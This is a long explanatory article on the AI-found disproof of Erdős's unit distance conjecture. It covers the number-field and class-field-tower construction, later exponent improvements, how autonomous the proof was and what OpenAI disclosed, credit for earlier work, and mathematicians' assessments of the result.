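Mathematicians had good reason to overlook this step, though it looks obvious when described this way. Sawin explains in the companion paper that repeating Erdős's construction in any other suitable fixed field gives the same bound, to leading order, as the Gaussian integers. Nothing in that result suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine authors, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a sequence of fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

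One difficulty is that the integers of a larger field do not form a grid in the plane. (An integer of a number field is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1.) For example, √5 − 2, about 0.236, is such an integer, and so are its powers, which get arbitrarily close to 0. A disc in the plane therefore contains infinitely many integers of the field. To get a finite set, the proof gives each number several positions. Replacing √5 by −√5 throughout preserves all sums and products, so a number in the field of degree 4 has two equally valid positions in the plane. The powers of √5 − 2 shrink in one position but grow in the other, where they are powers of about −4.236. Only finitely many integers of the field lie within a given distance of 0 in both positions.

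A field K of degree 2f that contains i has f positions, not counting mirror images. The proof uses only fields made by adding i to a field whose members are real in every position. In such a field, called a CM field, a number u with absolute value 1 in one position has absolute value 1 in all of them. This is because u has absolute value 1 when u × (conjugate of u) = 1, and if that equation is true in one position, it is true in every position.

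### Many numbers of absolute value 1

The other difficulty is that larger fields often lose unique factorization. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are ordinary integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1+√−5)(1−√−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Nineteenth-century mathematicians solved this problem with ideals. An ideal is a set of the field's integers that contains all sums of its members and all products of its members with integers of the field. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, but some ideals don't have this form. Every nonzero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way.

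Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by some number of the field gives the other. The class number h is the number of classes. It is 1 when every ideal consists of the multiples of a single number, as in the Gaussian integers. A large h means that unique factorization fails badly.

Let p be a prime that splits completely in K, into f conjugate pairs of prime ideals P and P′, and let k be a whole number. For each pair, choose an exponent a from 0 to k and form the ideal P^a × P′^(k−a), then multiply the f results together. Each pair allows k+1 choices, so there are (k+1)^f different products. There are only h classes, so by the pigeonhole principle at least (k+1)^f/h of these products lie in the same class.

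Any two ideals in that class differ by multiplication by a number α of the field. Dividing α by its conjugate gives a number u of absolute value 1, as with (2+i)/(2−i). By Lemma 2.2 of the companion paper, comparing a fixed ideal in the class with every ideal in the class, including itself, gives distinct numbers u with common denominator p^(2k). In the Gaussian integers with p = 5 and k = 1, the two ideals are the multiples of 2+i and the multiples of 2−i. Dividing 2+i by 2−i gives α = (3+4i)/5, so u = (−7+24i)/25, with denominator 5².

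The lemma is useful only if h grows no faster than some fixed number raised to the power f, because the number of choices grows like (k+1)^f.

### From numbers to unit distances

Let N = p^(2k) be the common denominator, and take all the numbers in K that become integers when multiplied by N. Each number's f positions together give one point in a space with f complex dimensions, and these points form a regular grid, called a lattice. Choose a centre in this space and a radius R of at least 2. The window is the finite set of lattice points whose f positions each lie within R of the centre's corresponding position.

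If x lies within R − 1 of the centre in every position and u is one of the numbers from the previous step, then x+u is also in the window, because adding u moves x by exactly 1 in every position. If we keep only one of the positions, the window becomes a finite set of points in the ordinary plane, in which x and x+u are exactly 1 apart. No two points of the window coincide there, because two different numbers differ in every position.

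The last step is to bound the number of points in the window. For a nonzero integer of K, the product of its absolute values over the f positions is at least 1, so at least one of them is at least 1. Different points of the window therefore differ by at least 1/N in some position, and the window holds at most (9R²N²)^f points. For the lower bound, averaging over all possible centres shows that for some centre the inner part of the window holds at least as many points as expected from its volume.

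Lemma 2.1 of the companion paper shows that the set has at most Y^f points and at least ½X^f unit pairs, where X and Y do not depend on f. If X is greater than Y, the number of unit pairs is at least ½ n^(log X/log Y), with an exponent that is above 1 and stays the same as f grows. The disproof therefore reduces to finding infinitely many fields for which the same X and Y work.

The proof depends on controlling the discriminant of K, a whole number that measures how thinly K's integers are spread through the f-dimensional space. The root discriminant is the 2f-th root of this number and measures its size per degree. Suppose the root discriminant is at most r for every field in the sequence. Then the lattice is dense enough for the count of pairs, and the class number h is at most r^(2f), because the class number of such a field is at most its discriminant. Putting these estimates into the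 two bounds gives X/Y = π(k+1)/(18r³). For any fixed r, k can be chosen large enough to make this ratio exceed 1.

### The tower that keeps the discriminant small

Most sequences of fields fail this test. For example, if one keeps adding square roots of new primes, the root discriminant grows without limit because more and more primes ramify. A prime ramifies in a field if one of its prime factors there is repeated, as happens to 2 in the Gaussian integers, where 2 = −i(1+i)². Only ramified primes divide the discriminant, so the root discriminant stays bounded if the same few primes ramify, and only mildly, as the fields grow. An infinite class field tower is a sequence of this kind.

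The companion paper's example allows ramification only at 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 until it adds i, which also allows ramification at 2. The root discriminant is therefore always at most 510,510, the product of these seven primes. The prime 101 must split completely at every stage.

Such a tower goes on forever if the group formed by all its symmetries is infinite. Every member of a group can be built from its generators, and equations between the generators are called relations. A group with few relations can be infinite, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that a symmetry group of the kind needed here is infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations.

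The example has five generators, one for each of the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33, which lie in the first field of the tower. The restriction on ramification leaves at most five relations, and forcing 101 to split in every field of the tower adds one more, for a total of at most six. Six is less than 5²/4, or 6.25, so the group is infinite and the tower never ends. A second split prime would raise the bound to seven relations, and the criterion would no longer guarantee an infinite tower.

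With r = 510,510, k must be at least about 7.6 × 10^17, and the common denominator 101^(2k) has about 3 × 10^18 digits. The exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. It is so close to 1 partly because the example uses the smallest k that works, which makes X larger than Y by only about one part in 10^18. Doubling k would raise the exponent to about 1 + 2 × 10^−20.

### How the model's own argument differed

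People who read the model's proof contributed a good deal to this version. The original answer, which OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces in full, has the same overall structure but uses harder number theory. The original uses many split primes, each to the first power only, whereas the companion paper uses high powers of a single prime. Sawin had the idea of using one prime after reading the model's proof.

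With t split primes, the pigeonhole step starts from 2^(tf) ideals, and there is no free k to enlarge. The model therefore had to make 2^t larger than the losses from the class number, but each extra split prime added relations to the symmetry group, which could make the tower finite. It solved this by letting a large number ℓ of primes ramify. The logarithm of the loss per degree then grows like ℓ log ℓ, while the Golod–Shafarevich condition allows a number of split primes proportional to ℓ², so 2^t exceeds the loss when ℓ is large enough.

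Alon and colleagues call this part "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, because Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already shown how to build an infinite tower with infinitely many split primes. The model started from a field of degree 3 and built its tower in steps of degree 3. Its stated reason was to avoid complications with the prime 2. The companion paper instead uses steps of degree 2, which Victor Wang suggested, and this version was slightly simpler to write down.

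The model's answer proves somewhat more than the question required. The prompt asked about Erdős's sharper conjecture, that for some constant C the number of unit pairs is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for all large n. A construction could refute this by exceeding the bound for each C, even if its exponent tended to 1. The model's construction achieves an exponent of 1+δ for a fixed δ > 0, so it also refutes the weaker conjecture that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)). According to OpenAI's manuscript, the result also refutes a related 1997 conjecture about sets in which every point has many neighbours at one common distance, where that distance may vary from point to point.

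### Better exponents

The model's proof gives no value for δ. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin gets an exponent of 1.014114 by making the argument more efficient step by step. The simple version needs a prime that splits completely, and in a field with many square roots the smallest such prime is usually large. Sawin allows primes to split only partially, so he can use 2, 3, 5 and 7. He also replaces the class number with a smaller quantity, the relative class number. His example has 13 ramified primes, from 3 to 43, and uses 22 primes between 2 and 179 to produce the unit steps. It takes the 50th power of 2 and much lower powers of the large primes. These choices reach the limit set by the Golod–Shafarevich condition.

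Sawin's theorem is about infinitely many values of n, but the old bound also fails for the large values in between. Those gaps can be filled by placing copies of a smaller set side by side. Together with his remarks on the spacing of the set sizes, this gives an exponent of about 1.007 for every large n.

Others soon improved the number. Michael Emmerich, a computer scientist who says he does not specialize in algebraic number theory, treated Sawin's choice of primes and powers as an optimization problem. *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) reports 1.0152 with Sawin's 13 ramified primes and 1.031 with 67, so most of the improvement came from using more primes. Naslund then also sharpened some of the estimates and posted a value of 1.03583 on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow.

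Tao's post of early July uses that figure, putting the exponent's excess over 1 between 0.03583 and 1/3. Emmerich mentions MathOverflow reports of slightly more than 0.036. These newer numbers have had less scrutiny than Sawin's. In late June, the online table *A curated collection of optimization constants* listed 1.014 as its main entry, with 1.03583 starred in parentheses. With an exponent of 1.03583, and Erdős's constant again set to 1 for illustration, the new construction overtakes the grid when n has about 600 billion digits, down from more than 10^30 digits.

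The true exponent is still unknown, but it lies between about 1.036 and 4/3. Sawin showed that his form of the argument could not give an exponent above 1.243, even if class numbers did not weaken the bound. Raising the lower bound to 4/3 would therefore take a different construction or a substantial change to this one. Any improvement to the upper bound would need a new idea about circles.

### What mathematicians have built on the disproof

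The Lean formalizations make an error in the new part of the argument unlikely. The one in *Beyond the Library* states two older theorems as labelled axioms instead of proving them, much as a referee checks a new argument without re-proving every theorem it cites. Anyone who later formalizes those theorems can replace the axioms with proofs.

In his post, Tao tries to recover the result with as little number theory as possible. He describes an intermediate construction that somebody found with the help of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. It uses fields made by adding i and the square roots of many medium-sized primes, with no class field tower. Both the degree and the number of split primes grow, giving n^(1+c/log log log n) unit pairs. The triple logarithm grows more slowly than Erdős's double one, so the bound is better than his, although the exponent still tends to 1. This bound would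 have refuted the sharper conjecture in OpenAI's prompt. Tao can easily imagine a person or a machine finding this construction first and then improving it with a tower.

The technique has already spread to other problems. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) discusses the disproof alongside a recent counterexample to the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers. That conjecture, which goes back to Erdős and Szemerédi, was that if you take all pairs of numbers from a large set of n numbers, at least one of the number of different sums and the number of different products is close to n². For example, the set {1, 2, ..., n} has few sums but many products, and the first n powers of 2 have few products but many sums.

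Extending the method to the unit distance problem's closest relatives looks much harder. In the companion paper, Sawin analyzes distinct distances and three-dimensional unit distances. The loss from the discriminant is about as large as before, but each small prime P contributes only a factor near 1 + 1/P, whereas in the plane it at least doubled the number of choices. A tower with enough suitable primes would have a discriminant far too large for such small gains to overcome.

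*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (Pohoata, 2026) also uses high-degree fields, though in a different way, to settle another problem. The problem is to place n points in a square of side 1, and draw a line through each, so that every point is as far as possible from the other points' lines. Cohen, Pohoata and Zakharov had shown that the smallest of these distances is at most about n^(−2/3), but the best earlier construction gave only about n^(−0.81). The new paper proves that the exponent −2/3 is correct.

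Pohoata remarks that this proof uses fields very differently from the unit distance and sum-product constructions. In those, the gain multiplies as the degree increases, and the discriminant has to stay under control. In this proof, one can fix the field first and then let the number of points grow, so neither a tower nor split primes are needed. The same construction also disproves a conjecture about points and lines over finite fields that Pohoata made with Hunter, Verstraëte and Zhang.

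## How autonomous was the unit distance proof, and what did OpenAI disclose?

OpenAI wrote twice in its announcement that AI had solved the unit distance problem "autonomously". Outsiders can check this claim better than most such claims, because OpenAI printed the prompt and the model's original answer in the paper that presents the proof. OpenAI did not publish the computing cost or the number of other problems the model failed to solve, and it does not appear to have done so since.

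### From the prompt to the published paper

OpenAI writes that it was testing a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems to find out whether advanced models can contribute to research. It says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem, or used a scaffold, which is extra software that steers a model through possible proof strategies. Nobody outside the company can confirm these statements without access to the model.

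An AI system wrote the prompt, in which it asked the model to settle the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture and spelled out what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish. The prompt contains no hint of the answer and does not mention number fields. According to its last paragraph, partial progress, such as an improvement on the n^(4/3) upper bound, does not count. OpenAI added that mathematicians would regard such an improvement as a major advance.

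The model then produced hundreds of pages of reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives an impression of that reasoning. The model first looks for a loophole in the wording of the question and finds none. It then tries to beat Erdős's grid with other arrangements. One, built like the corners of a high-dimensional cube, gives only about ½ n log₂ n unit pairs, far fewer than the grid. The model also considers CM fields, but finds that the only integers of such a field with absolute value 1 in every position are roots of unity, which are too few to help. Later it returns to number fields and raises the possibility that their enormous degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". The finished proof gets around the earlier obstacle by allowing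 fractions with a common denominator.

The answer is about three pages long. OpenAI's researchers and mathematicians examined it carefully only after an AI grading pipeline had rated it very likely correct. They checked and rewrote it with AI assistance and sent a draft to outside mathematicians. This took about two weeks, if Scientific American is right about when OpenAI gave the model the problem.

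Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers. Litt writes in the companion paper that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine authors, thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the simplified argument fits in a few pages. People might have been less willing to work through a longer one.

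Alon and colleagues use "the AI proof" to mean a file that the model first generated "in one shot" and that people then refined by working with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. They say the refinement affected only the exposition. One of them, Arul Shankar, calls the proof "quite well written up", but some of the credit for that belongs to the people who refined it. In OpenAI's 18-page published paper, people reorganized the proofs and added references and background material.

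Scientific American reported on 21 May that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought. This seems to be true of the model's reasoning, but the paper includes its final answer word for word.

### Four meanings of "autonomously"

"Autonomous" is a good description of how the proof was found, but only partly describes how it was checked. People chose the problem and did most of the explaining.

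Erdős posed the question, Bloom put it on his list, and OpenAI decided to test its model on a collection of such problems. The AI system that wrote the prompt used the sharper of Erdős's two conjectures, which is easier to refute. That choice could have mattered, but the model's answer refuted both.

Gowers writes that nobody intervened in the search for the proof after OpenAI had trained the model and given it the problem. The prompt and the answer support this. The phrase "in one shot" means that a single response contained the whole proof, but the model may have made other attempts at the same prompt, and the grading pipeline may have selected the one that worked. Even so, no person would have supplied any of the mathematics.

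AI did the first round of checking. This matters because a company that runs a model on a long list of problems cannot ask specialists to read every answer. But OpenAI did not report how often its grading pipeline approves a wrong proof, so the pipeline's "high confidence" is not enough evidence by itself that a proof is correct. The announcement relied on human experts, and the Lean versions came later. One is in *Beyond the Library*. Another, by a program called Aleph Prover, is roughly 33,000 lines long and assumes the same two older theorems.

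Bloom writes that the original proof was "completely valid" but that OpenAI researchers and the outside mathematicians significantly improved it. OpenAI similarly says in its announcement that the companion paper gives a "substantially richer" picture than the original solution alone.

The announcement is therefore accurate if "solved" means that the model found the proof. The paper's statement on AI use opens with the stronger claim that the problem was solved "in a completely automated fashion", but then lists the human steps that followed.

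### What OpenAI released and what it withheld

On 20 May OpenAI released the proof, the companion paper, a version of the chain of thought and a chart of success rates. To make the chart, OpenAI returned to the problem after verifying the proof and measured how often its models solved it with different amounts of "test-time compute", the computing a model uses while working on an answer.

The text of the announcement gives no numbers, but Understanding AI reports, based on the chart, that the internal model solves the problem only about half the time, even with the largest budget. At that rate, three independent attempts would yield at least one proof seven times out of eight, so the original success was not a fluke. As with the ten reruns of Problem 1196, though, OpenAI measured the rate on a problem it already knew the model could solve.

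OpenAI called the chain of thought "abridged" in the announcement, but the document is headed "rewritten" and described in its abstract as a "rewritten summary". Rewriting can change the wording and emphasis of a text as well as shorten it, so the mathematicians were drawing conclusions about the model from an edited text. Shankar notes that a significant majority of the thoughts are attempts to build a counterexample, and infers that the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a leaning toward constructions. That inference depends on the summary's accuracy, since the rewriting determined how much space each line of thought received.

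OpenAI did not release the model, the full chain of thought or the computing cost. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, but OpenAI did not say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve.

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University writes in the companion paper that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Many mathematicians know about such failures from their own use of these models, but a newspaper reader may not. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

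OpenAI disclosed more about some later results. By August it had released a set of ten, each with a Lean formalization under an open licence, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026). In October it published 372 results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

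Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. They say the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Figures like these were missing in May, but these cannot be applied to the unit distance proof.

### Can other models find the proof?

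Since outsiders could not run OpenAI's model, several groups tried the problem on other models. Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos, which was not publicly available at the time, had also solved it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes their test system, in which isolated copies of the model develop possible solutions, one copy summarizes them, and further copies continue from the summary. This process is more elaborate than the single response that OpenAI describes.

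Litt called Anthropic's result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, which is consistent with the proof Anthropic published. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* gives a construction with n^(1 + c log log log n/log log n) unit pairs, for some constant c above 0. The amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 still shrinks to zero, but more slowly than in Erdős's grid. The construction therefore refutes the sharper conjecture in OpenAI's prompt but not the weaker one, n^(1+o(1)). Unlike the construction found with Mythos that Tao discusses, it uses a class field tower. According to The Decoder, Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well.

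Public models also provide some evidence. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, obtained a disproof from GPT-5.5 after giving it a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The paper describes the draft as "pursuing" a bound of the form n^(1+ε), which is a weaker claim than proving one.

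These attempts make it more believable that OpenAI's model found the proof without help. They are weaker evidence that a public model could have made the discovery first, because the people who ran them already knew the conjecture was false and the problem was worth the computing time. Gowers lists "look for a counterexample" as the first hint an expert would have needed, and a valuable one, since nearly everyone expected a proof.

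An experiment on the related sum-product conjecture was documented much more openly. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, used the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro with general instructions to plan, write and review a proof. The agent produced a correct disproof in seven of eight trials and reported a gap in its argument in the eighth. Huang reported an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per trial and released the code, intermediate outputs and proofs. People had already disproved the conjecture, so the experiment tested whether the model could rediscover a result.

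### Credit for the earlier ideas

According to Alon and colleagues, the unit distance proof relies crucially on ideas that may, "at least in retrospect", be attributed to earlier mathematicians. They name three sources. Two are the work of Golod and Shafarevich and that of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on infinite towers. The third is a paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who used small split primes and the pigeonhole principle to find two ideals in the same class, then made a useful number from the ratio of those ideals.

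The unit distance proof partly resembles Ellenberg and Venkatesh's work, but they needed only one number, and the size of its denominator mattered. The new proof needs a great many numbers and works with any fixed denominator. Alon and colleagues also list earlier uses of infinite class field towers in coding theory and sphere packing. High-degree fields were a natural choice in those subjects, which already deal with high-dimensional spaces, but applying them to points in the plane was new.

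The model's original answer cites no papers. It names a few classical results and introduces its main tool as "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting". OpenAI's published paper presents the construction of the tower as a special case of a method of Hajir and Maire, and credits Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna with developing the step that makes the primes split. But it does not cite Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The announcement names only Golod–Shafarevich theory, though it says the ideas were well known to algebraic number theorists.

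Wood complains in the companion paper that "Chat GPT's paper" does not properly reference the closely related work. She may have been reading an earlier draft, since OpenAI says people added references after the model produced its solution. If so, the published version addresses part of her complaint.

She argues more generally that when a human author leaves out an earlier paper, readers assume the author did not know it and had the idea independently. They can't assume this about a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier literature. Wood told Scientific American that a human who knew those results and did not credit them would be guilty of "professional malpractice".

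The model had been asked for a proof, however, and its answer was not a publication. OpenAI is responsible for the references, since it put its name on the paper and had people edit it. The edited paper still leaves out one of the three sources that the outside specialists named in their abstract.

Wang raises a different concern, about what he calls the implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies. He thinks the chain of thought probably indicates that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asks whether they expected an AI to derive headline results from their papers, with possible financial consequences, and whether mathematicians who post their work freely online also mean to make it available to AI.

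Accounts differ on whom to credit for the new result. The companion paper attributes it to "an internal model at OpenAI". Sawin, a co-author of that paper, credits "a team at OpenAI" in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. The paper with the original proof lists OpenAI as its only author.

### Ochigame and the Dutch press

Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, said in the press release of 2 June that recent AI-assisted results such as the unit distance proof raise "deep worries" about closed access, inadequate attribution of related ideas, and a lack of transparency about methods and resource consumption. The press release is reprinted in Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026).

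The criticism is strongest on access and resources. Only OpenAI could run the model, and the company did not say how much money or energy this took. The criticism is partly right about attribution, for the reasons above. It is weakest on methods, because OpenAI had published the prompt, the original answer and an outline of the steps between them. But the company had not explained how it trained the model or how its grading pipeline worked, and it had released only a rewritten version of the model's working.

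A headline in the newspaper de Volkskrant, which appears in Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI*, gives a harsher version, quoting someone as saying that OpenAI is "totaal niet open" (not open at all) about what exactly it did. Taken literally, this is too strong, since anyone can read what the model was asked and what it answered, but it is fair as a complaint about the computing and the failed attempts.

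OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Ochigame or the newspaper. Its mass release in October was less open in one respect than the May announcement. Leech and colleagues found that the release included prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

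## How important are the two results to mathematics?

Mathematicians thought well of both results but rated the unit distance disproof much higher. Gowers wrote in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that if a person had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to that. The previous proofs included the one for Problem 1196, which was five weeks old at the time.

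### Problem 1196

Tao called Price's result "a nice achievement" in Scientific American, but thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance. He said a kind of mental block had made the problem seem harder than it was. He found the method more promising because it offered "a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", meaning how they break down into primes.

Lichtman also cared most about the method. He had felt since graduate school that these problems belonged together, and he said the new approach confirmed this. On social media, according to Castelvecchi, he compared the approach to a chess opening that nobody had thought of because of "human aesthetics and convention". He had spent years on the question and co-wrote the paper that develops the method, so he could be expected to find it important.

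Litt, who works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, was less enthusiastic. He told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike AI's other recent solutions to Erdős problems. He was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics so far and critical of the hype around it, but he thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. He said the models could draw on far more mathematics than any person knows, reasoned well and did not tire, and he was puzzled that they were not already making big discoveries. These comments about AI in general appeared on 21 May, a day after OpenAI's announcement, in an article that does not mention the unit distance problem.

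The random walk has since led to a proof of Problem 1217 and a short proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. Both proofs support Lichtman's and Tao's hopes for the method. Most of its consequences so far concern primitive sets or closely related topics, so its value to the rest of number theory is still unclear.

### Nine opinions on the unit distance disproof

Of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, Alon and Bloom knew the problem's standing best. Alon had heard Erdős mention it in lectures, and he believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. He calls the solution "an outstanding achievement" because the problem was old and famous, the answer was surprising, and the construction uses fairly sophisticated number theory elegantly. He also says the question is more than a puzzle because it is closely connected to number theory and algebraic geometry.

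Several of the others are number theorists who had hardly heard of the problem, so they mainly praise the argument. Wood calls it a beautiful application of number theory to a natural, concrete question. Shankar calls it "a very beautiful idea", cleanly executed, and considers the proof very human, though extremely ingenious. The new proof keeps the primes and varies the field. Shankar writes that this approach is familiar in some parts of number theory, where people fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits. Class field towers are a much less common tool for problems in a fixed number of dimensions, such as those in the plane.

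Wang also notes that sequences of objects of increasing degree have been decisive in many other problems. Tsimerman would accept the paper for any journal. Litt calls it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he finds "exciting in itself", rather than as a sign of what may follow.

OpenAI had solicited the commentary, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, so it is worth looking for agreement elsewhere. Keith Devlin, a mathematician who once wrote a paper with Erdős, was not part of the group and was at least as enthusiastic. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, he writes that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. The nine commentators were also willing to criticize, as Wood's complaint about missing references shows.

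Bloom found it "surprising and impressive" that an AI had solved a problem of this calibre, and he had not expected it only a month after putting the problem on his top-ten list. He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's grid.

When Bloom assesses an AI-generated proof, he asks whether mathematicians have learned something new about the problem from it. His answer here is "a moderated yes". The disproof shows that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. But it contains no powerful new geometric tools or unexpected structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required, so some people in the field may be a little disappointed.

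Bloom also predicted that algebraic number theorists would soon look at other open problems in discrete geometry. The later work on sums and products and on the minimal distance problem supports his prediction. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the disproof as having already inspired further developments in both subjects.

### Why nobody had found the counterexample

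Bloom lists four conditions that a human would have had to meet to find the disproof. A good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős had often said he believed it, think it worth extending the grid construction to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems supply the right towers.

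Each of these is unlikely, and they tend to exclude one another. People who had spent years on the problem mostly worked in combinatorics, where few people need class field theory. Wood and Shankar know number theory well but had never come across the problem, and Litt had seen it only on Bloom's site.

Tsimerman came closest, since he looked for a counterexample in a sequence of number fields, and his failure to find one suggests that Bloom's list is incomplete. Anyone who tries this approach has to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting to require, which makes the fields harder to construct. Working through these choices is slow and often leads nowhere. Tsimerman calls the construction intimidating even for someone who knows the outcome, and warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

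Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine authors a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, and they might not have agreed to work on it. Her claim is plausible, given how quickly the group simplified the proof and improved the exponent, but nobody can test it now. The group would also have known from the request to look for a counterexample rather than a proof.

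Litt compares the disproof to other well-known problems solved by short, clever arguments, such as Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. He thinks such problems may stay open because the people working on them have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Both explanations fit the unit distance problem, and the first also fits Problem 1196. Litt thinks they should make mathematicians somewhat uncomfortable, because they suggest that specialization has prevented good work.

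### Measuring difficulty in hints

Gowers says he lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail, and concentrates instead on how hard the proof was to find. His group at Cambridge, which works on automatic theorem proving, has discussed an informal measure that he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof would be the length, in bits, of the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it.

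There are 2^k possible lists of k bits, so an expert who wasn't given the hints could try them all. Gowers therefore suggests a formula something like 2^k + t, where t is the time an expert needs to find the proof with the hints. Ten bits of hints replace about a thousand guesses, and 40 bits replace about a trillion. Writing the whole proof into the hints would make t small but 2^k enormous, and leaving the hints out would do the reverse. Gowers admits that the formula ignores the time an expert would spend following up wrong hints, but thinks one could adjust for that.

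He measures the length of a hint by imagining a book of standard advice in which the most useful entries have the shortest codes. The first hint for the unit distance problem, to look for a counterexample, could take a single bit, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. But it gave more information than that to people who expected a proof. If an expert had put the chance of a counterexample at, say, 1 in 30, the hint would have given that expert about five bits of information.

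The second hint is just as generic and enough to lead an expert from Erdős's grid to number fields. Gowers got the third hint from Sawin, who suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded in size. Sawin thought this would help substantially, but probably not enough to turn the rest of the proof into an exercise.

Gowers has the impression that the complete list would be fairly short. Many of the other ideas were in the literature, so an expert would either know them or need only be told to look them up. He suspects that the list for Guth and Katz's solution of the distinct distances problem would be quite a bit longer, because their proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He says he is "speculating wildly", but if he is right, he had some reason to be relieved that OpenAI's result was a disproof.

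One weakness of the measure is that it depends on who counts as an expert. Gowers's list is short for someone who already knows about infinite class field towers, but for a typical specialist in discrete geometry, the advice to use one would be a long and very surprising hint. The measure therefore leaves out much of what Bloom's conditions describe, the difficulty of one person having both the right knowledge and the right problem. This is less difficult for a large language model, because it has absorbed the literature of both fields.

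### Persistence, distant connections and new ideas

Several of the nine came to similar conclusions about what AI is good at. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery. Gowers mentions its encyclopaedic knowledge and says it can try hard to prove things that are probably false, because wasted time matters much less for a model than for a person. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed, though he says this is not yet robustly true. These remarks could easily lead to the view that AI excels at long searches and at finding distant connections but not at producing deep new ideas.

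The unit distance disproof fits this view fairly well, but Shankar drew a different conclusion from it. He noticed that the model's chain of thought moved quickly through ideas from many areas before methodically working out the crucial one. He thinks the paper shows that current models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through.

Problem 1196 fits the view less well. The result was a proof that the model found in about 80 minutes, so persistence had little to do with it. The von Mangoldt function came from a neighbouring part of number theory, so the connection was not a distant one. The model started from a different place than the experts had, and finding a starting point that also turns out to be useful for other problems, as this one has, is a large part of what people usually mean by having a new idea.

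The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. Gowers's example of a deep advance is Guth and Katz's work, which was deep partly because it brought unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry. Gowers thinks any remaining human advantage is almost certainly a matter of degree. People may still do some things much more efficiently than AI, but probably nothing that AI could not do in principle. Mathematicians can usually trace the ideas in a finished proof to older work, so doing this for an AI's proof is poor evidence that AI lacks deep ideas. A better test is whether AI can solve problems that experts expected to require deep ideas.

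### Gowers's bet and the results of autumn 2026

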